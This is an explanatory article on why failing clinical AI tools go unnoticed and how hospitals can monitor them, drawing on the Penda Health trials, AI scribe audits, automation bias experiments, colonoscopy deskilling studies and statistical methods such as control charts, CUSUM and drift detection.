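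The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms better than someone else's. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R) are also old. OpenAI told CNA that its newer models answer health questions much better. They may also be better at asking for missing details, but only another test with real users could show that.

A study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a more encouraging result. Penda's AI Consult tool also used GPT-4o, but in a different way. The users were clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. They didn't have to decide what to ask, because the tool read the patient's record whenever they finished an important field. Its instructions included Kenyan guidelines and the resources available at Penda. It then showed a green tick, a yellow warning that they could open or ignore, or a red warning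 that they had to acknowledge before continuing.

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

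At first the tool had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that the replies often arrived too late, which a test of the model's answers alone would not have revealed. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had left to collect medicine. Penda made the tool faster, adjusted its instructions, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% in the main study period.

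OpenAI funded the Penda study and helped write it. The reviewers judged only the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, so a green response was weak reassurance.

A later trial at the same clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with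 the tool. The trial added no incentives to use it, so we can't tell whether Penda's earlier coaching would have made a difference to patients. So few treatments failed that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

The experts in that trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewing red warnings helps find bad advice, but it can't reveal mistakes that the tool marked green.

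### When the supplier changes the model or the prompt

The behaviour of a tool like AI Consult depends on its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each case. Penda controlled how often red warnings appeared by rewording these instructions and changing the examples in them. An early version gave too many warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made it more lenient. Penda made this change itself, but a hospital that buys a scribe may not know when its supplier changes the prompt or replaces the underlying model.

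Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether the product it uses today is the one it approved. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* adds that because the models are proprietary, outsiders have to judge them by their output.

An update can make a model better at one task and worse at another. Guan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions over time. Suppose a supplier sets its scribe to write shorter notes. Clinicians like the new drafts and edit them less, which looks like an improvement to the hospital, but more of the drafts leave out symptoms such as the woman's weight loss. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how much clinicians edit, partly because a fall may mean that they have stopped reading carefully.

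A fixed set of test cases can catch some of these changes. The hospital might record 50 consultations with actors and, for each one, list ten facts the note must contain and some false statements it must not. Staff then run the same recordings through the scribe after every update. If the old version left out 15 of the 500 facts and the new one leaves out 40, the scribe has probably got worse. A language model can produce a different note each time from the same recording, so staff should run each case several times to learn how much the results normally vary. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, staff have to repeat the test on a schedule.

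The lists of facts should come from the transcript rather than from a clinician's note, because a scribe that recorded everything correctly would lose marks if it were graded against a note that differed from the transcript. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers, and every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. The notes averaged 11 such differences in one collection and 7 in the other.

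Test cases cover only what their writers thought of, and may be easier than real consultations. In *One note in three*, the scribes made errors in 43% of notes from mock consultations between real clinicians and actors, but in only 18% of notes from scenarios the researchers had written to contain traps. A small test set is also likely to miss rare errors. If an error affects one note in 500, a set of 50 notes will usually contain no examples of it. And test cases can't show how scribes perform in a noisy clinic, or whether clinicians correct the drafts.

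### Reviewing samples by hand

To find problems that the test cases miss, a hospital can ask clinicians to review a random sample of real notes, ideally with the recordings. The main difficulty is that experts often disagree. At Penda, two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Despite training and worked examples, their agreement on whether a visit contained an error had a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two sets of ratings of 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07.

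When reviewers agree this little, the measured error rate can rise or fall because the hospital changed reviewers. The hospital could detect this by including some notes from earlier rounds in each new sample. Reviewers would probably also disagree less on narrow questions, such as whether the note records the allergy the patient mentioned, than on a rating of overall quality.

### Using a second model as judge

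Expert review is slow, so many developers use a second language model to check the first one's output. In the Penda study, two such judges agreed with physicians about errors in history-taking slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.28 and 0.31, compared with 0.26), but agreement between physicians was itself low. The judges also rated the tool more favourably, estimating that it reduced treatment errors by 19% and 22%, compared with the physicians' estimate of 13%. OpenAI made both judges and the model they were judging.

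AI judges do best when they have a specific statement to check. Fox and colleagues cite one that compared summaries of hospital stays with the patients' records and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in the summaries. That figure doesn't cover anything the summaries left out.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes to test judges on omissions. Each pair had a correct note and a copy with one known error. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight designs, judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Rewording the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem.

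The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, in line with the 18% at Davis, the method would find about 66 of them, miss 114 and wrongly flag 51 complete notes. A hospital could use it to choose notes for human review, but not to declare the remaining notes complete. The hospital would also have to recalibrate the method on its own notes, because the settings that worked on the test pairs did not work on the commercial scribes.

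The number of errors a judge confirms can depend heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had the same model judge 1,295 possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A hospital that uses a judge to track its scribe therefore has to keep the judge's model and instructions fixed, or an update to the judge will look like a change in the scribe. If the error rate jumps, staff can rerun the judge on old notes whose errors they already know. If its judgments on those notes have changed too, at least part of the jump comes from the judge.

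## Why clinicians rarely notice a failing model

Clinicians may see a model's outputs every day, but each sees too few cases of the condition it should flag to easily notice when it gets worse. Suppose a doctor sees 400 patients a year, and 3.3% of them, about 13, have the condition. With a sensitivity of 85%, the model misses about 2 of these cases a year. If sensitivity falls to 75%, it misses about 3.

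The doctor can learn almost nothing from one extra miss, because the number of misses varies by chance. She would have three or more in about three years out of ten if sensitivity stayed at 85%, and two or fewer in one year out of three if it had fallen to 75%. She would need to follow about 90 cases, over seven years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In a hospital with 100 such doctors, misses would rise from about 200 a year to about 330, which chance could not explain, but the increase would be visible only if someone added up the misses.

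A doctor may not learn about every patient the model misses. When the model flags a patient, she gets an alert and can judge whether it makes sense. When it misses one, her screen looks the same as it does for the hundreds of patients who are well. Unless she spots the illness herself, she finds out only if the patient gets worse in her care or a colleague tells her later, and an emergency doctor who hands over at the end of a shift may never hear the diagnosis. If she does spot the illness, she may not think of it as a miss, since the patient got the right treatment.

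Clinicians see individual false alerts, but not a change in how many there are. Only 12% of the patients whom version 1 of Epic's sepsis model flagged at Michigan had sepsis. If that share fell to 8%, a nurse who answers 100 such alerts a year would see 92 false alerts instead of 88. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that clinicians meet alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge a model's calibration across a population. Hundreds of US hospitals had started using the Epic model before anyone independently evaluated it.

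### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, but clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

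| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment resembles a silent failure in that the radiologists had come to trust the tool before it began to make mistakes. But an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of products in use, and no patient depended on the answers. Some of the gap may also exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The results show that a faulty tool can mislead even very experienced readers, but not how often this would happen in a clinic.

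A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and experience did not give full protection in the mammography experiment.

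Unlike a false mark, a cancer that the AI misses gives the reader nothing to check, and the reader may take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in routine screening is uncertain.

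An effect of that size would make a failing model both more harmful and harder to notice. Suppose a fault raises the number of cancers that the AI misses from 10 in 100 to 20. Readers working alone would find about 14 of those 20, but readers with the AI's output would find only 8. The other 12 cancers would go undiagnosed, and the readers would have only 8 chances, instead of 14, to notice that the AI had missed a cancer.

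Deferring to a model can be reasonable. If a model is right 95% of the time, a busy clinician who always agrees with it will usually be right too. Sánchez also suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check, because the reader can look at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. This is a hypothesis, but there is evidence that doctors follow wrong advice from language models. In one trial, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six written cases. For some of them, the advice was deliberately wrong in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who got the model's normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

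The source of the advice may matter little. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. But a faulty model gives the same bad advice throughout the hospital, while a colleague's bad advice reaches only the people who ask for it.

Developers often add explanations, such as a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced the model, to help clinicians tell when to disagree. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an overlay. The gain from adding the overlay was not statistically significant. These figures average over all the scans, so they don't show whether the overlay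 helped when the AI was wrong. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation may increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement with an AI can also make clinicians more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. When they changed their rating, it was often because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they became more certain without learning anything new about the image.

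AI can still help readers find more cancers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screens were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. But the trial tested a system that was working well, so hospitals also need the evidence from the automation bias experiments, which suggest what readers do when a system isn't.

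### Alerts that nobody reads

Frequent false alerts have the opposite effect. At Tufts Medicine, Epic's sepsis model would have produced 24 false alerts for every true one if each hourly prediction were counted separately. A nurse who has responded to twenty false alerts in a row has good reason to spend less time on the next one. This alert fatigue also hides a failing model, because clinicians who close alerts without reading them can't notice that the alerts have become less accurate.

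Many record systems log whether a clinician accepts or overrides an alert, so a hospital can easily calculate an override rate. The rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose staff at each of two hospitals override 90 of 100 sepsis alerts. At the first hospital, only 5 of the 100 patients have sepsis, and staff act on the alerts for all 5. Every override is correct, but the model is poor. At the second hospital, 40 patients have sepsis. Staff act on the alerts for 10 of them and override the other 30, so they are ignoring a good model.

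To tell the two apart, someone has to look up what happened to the patients behind the overridden alerts. Even a correct alert may have been useless. At the two Houston hospitals, half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun. A doctor who has already started antibiotics will close such an alert without harming the patient.

At the Penda clinics in Nairobi, many red warnings went unresolved. The warnings often arrived too late, and experts in the later trial found few of them unsafe or inappropriate, so an unresolved warning did not necessarily mean the advice was bad.

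Clinicians may also reject good advice because it contradicts their first impression. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, though they didn't test this. Five radiology societies call the tendency to reject a machine's information "algorithmic aversion" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

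A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that staff agree with whatever it recommends. A steady rate can also hide a decline. If staff act on about one alert in ten out of habit, the override rate will stay near 90% even as the model gets worse. Sánchez proposes tracking overrides and disagreements as a safety measure, but says that researchers still need to test whether it works.

The reasons clinicians give for an override can be more useful than the override rate. When doctors typed that cyclosporine was an eye drop, the hospital learned which rule was wrong and why. A menu that offers only "not clinically relevant" would have recorded the same overrides without identifying the error.

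### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A clinician can notice that an AI is missing things only if they can find those things without it. A study from Poland suggests that this ability may fade quickly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

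At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, performed both sets.

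After the software was introduced, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only AI days with non-AI days would have concluded that the software added about three percentage points, and would have missed that both rates were lower than before its introduction. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

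Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra workload could have lowered detection because endoscopists were tired or short of time. Data on how long they spent looking might have settled this, but the researchers had none.

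Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The centre with the highest rate beforehand (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 points), and a centre that has had an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three. Endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063). If they did miss more growths, they probably missed mostly smaller ones.

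Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmful only if the hospital lets the unaided skill decline too far. A changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a patient examined on a day without AI faces the same risk either way. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

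The closest attempt so far to repeat it found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

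| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. Three of the experienced endoscopists had improved and three had declined. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

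The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were switching between AI and non-AI days, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. The studies also used different measures. If the Polish endoscopists were missing mainly small adenomas, a measure that starts at 5 mm could have left out much of the decline.

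Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in examinations without AI in a three-year study at one Japanese centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring and notes that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. It also notes that the research team included developers of the software. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. This could mean that the software distracts them with trivial growths, but the study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that the matching did not remove.

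The evidence is therefore too mixed to say that AI makes endoscopists worse. But it gives hospitals a reason to measure endoscopists' unaided performance separately, because a decline would not show while the software is on and working.

### Suspicions that go no further

Even a clinician who suspects a problem may not report it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) says that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low, and that hospitals shouldn't rely on these reports to find an AI's errors. Several features of these tools probably discourage reporting, though how much each one matters is uncertain.

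Clinicians often can't tell from a single error whether a model is failing. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% misses four in ten septic patients even when it is working as expected. One missed patient is therefore normal, and a doctor who reported it as a fault would look foolish. She could detect a problem only if she knew what share of septic patients the model was missing overall, and she doesn't have that figure.

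She may also be unsure whether the tool or its user made the mistake. If a scribe adds a false allergy to a note and a GP signs it, the error is the GP's as well. According to Nash and colleagues, the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision that follows from using it. A clinician who reports the software's error could therefore be admitting their own. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that clinicians may also find it safer to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if they turn out to be wrong.

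Sánchez cites an opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. These notes would protect clinicians and document disagreements with the AI that otherwise exist only in their memory.

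Clinicians who suspect a problem may also not know whom to tell. An IT help desk deals with software that has stopped working, and an incident system is usually for recording harm to patients. Neither has an obvious place for a nurse's impression that the sepsis alerts have become less useful since the summer. A nurse who reports it anyway and hears nothing back will probably not bother next time.

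When staff report few misses, the reports are also hard to interpret. In the hospital with 100 doctors, misses rose from about 200 a year to 330. If staff report one miss in 50, the hospital receives about 4 reports in the first year and 7 in the second. A manager could easily attribute the difference to chance, or take 7 reports in a year as a sign that the model is working well.

### Problems that clinicians find quickly

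Clinicians are good at noticing outputs that contradict what they can see or already know. The users in Boston knew something was wrong when they saw a mammogram suggested for a two-month-old boy, and the Dutch clinic queried "continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note. They could recognize each error from one output for one patient, without statistics.

Clinicians also notice sudden increases in their workload. Suppose a ward normally gets two sepsis alerts a shift and one night gets twelve. If alerts arrive independently, that would happen by chance less than once in 500,000 shifts, and the nurses will probably call someone about it before the shift ends. But the same ward would get no alerts in about one shift in seven with nothing wrong, so a quiet night gives them no reason to call. If a doctor normally sees a reminder once a month, three months without one would happen by chance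 about one time in twenty, and by then she has probably stopped expecting it.

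## How monitoring detects a drop in performance

Combining results from across a hospital can reveal changes that no single clinician would notice. To do this, a monitoring system needs a baseline that describes how the model behaves when it is working correctly, regular measurements, a rule for how large a difference from that baseline should raise an alarm, and a named person who receives the alarm.

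### The baseline

A developer's published figures make a poor baseline, because the model may fall short of them from the first day. Local validation on the hospital's past patients gives a better one, but those data can be out of date. In London, researchers set the thresholds for Google's mammography program using historical images and had to raise them after about two weeks of live use.

A silent trial is usually the best source of a baseline. The model runs on data from current patients through the hospital's own data feeds and machines, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Staff can record how often each input is missing, how the scores are distributed and how many patients would trigger an alert. Once the diagnoses arrive, they can add sensitivity, positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* suggests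 also recording the characteristics of the inputs when the hospital accepts a model, so that staff can compare later data with them.

A short trial can give a misleading baseline. A two-week trial in May can't measure how the model performs in winter, and a small number of cases leaves the starting figures uncertain. If the model flags 34 of 40 patients with the condition, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. Accuracy figures from a silent trial are also harder to compare with those collected after launch, because treatment prompted by the alerts starts to change the outcomes.

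### What can be measured, and when

Some measurements are available within hours and others take months. Each can miss certain failures.

| Measurement | Available | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, number of predictions | Same day | Broken data feeds, changed codes | Inputs that arrive but now mean something different |
| Spread of scores, alert rate | Same day or week | New equipment, new software, different patients | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out; new treatments that change the risk |
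| PPV | After diagnoses for flagged patients | More false alerts | Patients the model failed to flag |
| Sensitivity, calibration | After diagnoses for all patients | More missed patients, wrong risks | Illness nobody diagnosed; declines in small groups |
| Deaths, complications, length of stay | Often months later | Whether patients are doing worse | The cause |

PPV takes less work to calculate than sensitivity because staff only have to follow up the flagged patients. In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, that means 170 people. To calculate sensitivity, staff also need to find out which of the other 830 were ill.

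*AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the US, recommends monitoring the model's statistics, patient outcomes, and whether clinicians use the tool as intended. It describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model's AUC was above the usual standard, even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong.

### Late, borrowed and missing labels

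When diagnoses take up to eight weeks to confirm, a fault that begins in January may not appear in the accuracy figures until March. Calculating January's figures early can be misleading, because the cases confirmed first may be the obvious ones that the model was most likely to catch. A hospital can avoid this by waiting the same number of weeks before it evaluates the model on each month's cases.

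For image-reading software, a hospital can use the radiologist's report as a stand-in for the correct answer. The report is ready almost at once, and software can compare its text with the AI's output. If the two start to differ on images from one scanner, staff can check whether that scanner has been upgraded. But radiologists who have seen the AI's output may adopt its mistakes, so agreement can stay high, or even rise, as the AI gets worse.

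Drift can also make the labels unreliable. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) points out that programs which extract labels from doctors' notes may become less accurate when the patients change. A hand-checked sample can also become unrepresentative. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts for men are wrong, and 20% of its alerts for women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month and finds that about 9% are wrong. If the mix of patients reverses and the hospital keeps checking the same numbers of men and women, it will still find about 9%, although the true figure is now about 19%.

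Some cases would get no label unless the hospital arranged one. If AI reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals would lose the usual audits that compare two readings. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. The selection has to be random because clinicians are likely to query X-rays where something already seems wrong. If the selected X-rays were mixed into their ordinary work, the radiologists would not know what the AI had decided.

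Random re-reading requires many images because most of them are normal. Suppose 1% of the X-rays that the AI calls normal contain something important. A radiologist who re-reads 200 of them will find two such cases on average, but about one time in eight will find none. The hospital would have to re-read about 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The proposal is untested, and UK rules currently require a human to sign off every report. The same method would work for a sepsis score, with clinicians reviewing the charts of randomly chosen patients who triggered no alert.

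### Control charts and cumulative sums

The hospital needs to separate real changes in its measurements from ordinary variation. The simplest way is to use a control chart. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week, and its sepsis model flagged an average of 140 a week during the silent trial.

1. Staff work out how much the weekly count varies when nothing is wrong. If chance were the only cause, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, would be √(1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 11.
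2. They draw a line at the average, 140, and limits three standard deviations either side, at 107 and 173.
3. Each week they plot the new count.
4. A count outside the limits raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens about once in 370 weeks.

Real counts vary more than this because of holidays, winter infections and other changes in who comes to hospital. Staff should therefore set the limits from the variation they observed during the baseline period, or they will get too many false alarms.

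A control chart detects a large change quickly. If the count tripled, as recall rates did on some of the Aberdeen machines, the first point would be far outside the limits. The chart is slower to detect a modest change because it compares each week's count with the limits separately. If a changed code for the lactate test lowered the average to 120 alerts a week, each week's count would have only about a one in ten chance of falling below the lower limit of 107. The hospital would then wait about ten weeks on average for an alarm.

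A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small weekly differences. To detect a fall from the normal count of 140 to 120, staff subtract each week's count from the midpoint, 130. They add the result to a running total, reset the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raise an alarm when it reaches 30. In the example below, the fault begins in week 2.

| Week | Alerts | 130 minus alerts | Running total |
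|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 123 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 118 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 125 | 5 | 24 |
| 5 | 115 | 15 | 39 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 5, although every count is within the control chart's limits. With these settings, it would detect the fall after about four weeks on average, while the control chart would take about ten, and their false alarm rates would be similar. This version detects only falls, so staff would need a second chart to detect rises.

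Both charts can raise an alarm just because the patients have changed. An older group of patients will probably have more abnormal X-rays. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a CUSUM that adjusts for age and sex. They tested it by running stored chest X-rays from a British hospital trust through two commercial AI products. For each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, they estimated how likely the AI was to report it in a patient of a given age and sex. The chart then compared two explanations for each new result: the AI was behaving as before, or its odds of reporting the finding had doubled. A second chart checked whether the odds had halved.

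Suppose the AI would normally report a finding in 10% of patients like this one. The odds are 1 to 9, and doubling them to 2 to 9 gives a probability of 18%. If the AI reports the finding, the chart adds the natural logarithm of 18/10, about 0.6; otherwise, it subtracts about 0.1. For an older patient with an expected rate of 40%, a positive result adds only about 0.36 because it is less surprising. The researchers simulated 5,000 sequences in which nothing had changed, and set each alarm limit so that about 5% of the sequences would cross it by chance.

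### How many patients it takes

No chart can detect a fall in sensitivity until enough patients have had the condition. For the fall from 85% to 75% that a single doctor would take years to notice, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection, the number of patients with the condition that the hospital needs is:

n = (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 91

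The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots reflect how much each result varies by chance. The hospital would raise an alarm at 20 misses among the 91 patients, since it would expect about 14 if nothing had changed and about 23 if sensitivity had fallen to 75%.

Finding 91 patients with the condition requires seeing many more than 91 patients. In the table below, 3.3% is the share of hospitalisations with sepsis at Tufts Medicine, and 0.8% is roughly the share of women with cancer in the London silent trial.

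| Question | Patients with the condition | Encounters at 3.3% | Encounters at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has sensitivity fallen from 85% to 75%? | 91 | 2,750 | 11,400 |
| Has it fallen from 85% to 80%? | 342 | 10,400 | 42,800 |
| Has it fallen from 85% to 75%, if the 85% is itself an estimate from an equally large sample? | 197 in each period | 6,000 in each | 24,600 in each |

Tufts had about 2,900 hospitalisations a week, so it could collect 91 sepsis cases in under a week. A hospital a tenth of that size would take more than two months. The two London services together would need about ten weeks, and would then have to wait for the diagnoses. The third row shows that if the silent trial is smaller, with fewer cases in the baseline, the hospital needs even more cases later.

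Monitoring a subgroup takes even longer. Tufts had 54 septic patients under 34 in eleven weeks, so it would need more than four months to find 91. A large decline in that group could go undetected for most of that time, even if the overall figure was accurate to within a few points.

### False alarms from many tests

A 5% risk of a false alarm on each test leads to frequent false alarms when a hospital runs many tests. Suppose a hospital has 20 models and tests each one every month in five groups of patients. That is 100 tests, so it should expect about five false alarms a month even if every model is working perfectly. If the tests are independent, the chance of a month with no false alarms is less than 1%.

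The hospital could require stronger evidence before a test raises an alarm. If it lowers the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 0.05% per test, the risk of any false alarm in a month falls to about 5%. But each test for a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% then needs about 237 patients with the condition instead of 91, so real problems take longer to detect.

A less strict approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false. A team that accepts one false alarm in ten can expect about nine of every ten alarms it investigates to be real. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that control this share as new results arrive.

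Testing the same data repeatedly causes a similar problem. If staff rerun an ordinary 5% test every Monday on all the cases so far, the chance of at least one false alarm rises well above 5%. They need a limit designed for the whole sequence of tests, like the one Luis and colleagues found by simulation. However, Luis and colleagues ran 60 charts, covering every finding in both directions for two products, without correcting for the number of charts. They got four alarms, three for one product and one for the other. About three would be expected by chance, so some or all of the four may have been false.

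### Tests that need no labels

Because labels are scarce and slow to arrive, researchers have looked for ways to detect a drop in performance from a model's inputs and outputs alone. The most common method checks whether recent data differ from earlier data. For a single input, such as age, staff can compare the averages from the two periods. An X-ray has too many pixels for that, so researchers first use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and then test whether the lists from the two periods differ.

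Kore and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. They reduced each image to 512 numbers and combined these with the outputs of a model that detects 14 findings. They used the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 as a natural experiment. Their test detected one change some time after the first wave began and another some time after it ended, while the model's average AUC stayed nearly the same.

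Part of the explanation is that COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. The AUC could show that the model still recognised an enlarged heart, but not whether it was useful for the new disease. The labels may also have contained errors, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. The experiment therefore shows that an average AUC can miss an important change in the patients, but it does not show that the change harmed anyone.

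Each comparison used images taken a month or two apart, so the end of the wave also counted as a change. A moving baseline like this can detect sudden changes but may miss a slow decline, because each month looks much like the ones just before it. A fixed baseline from the silent trial would detect a slow decline better.

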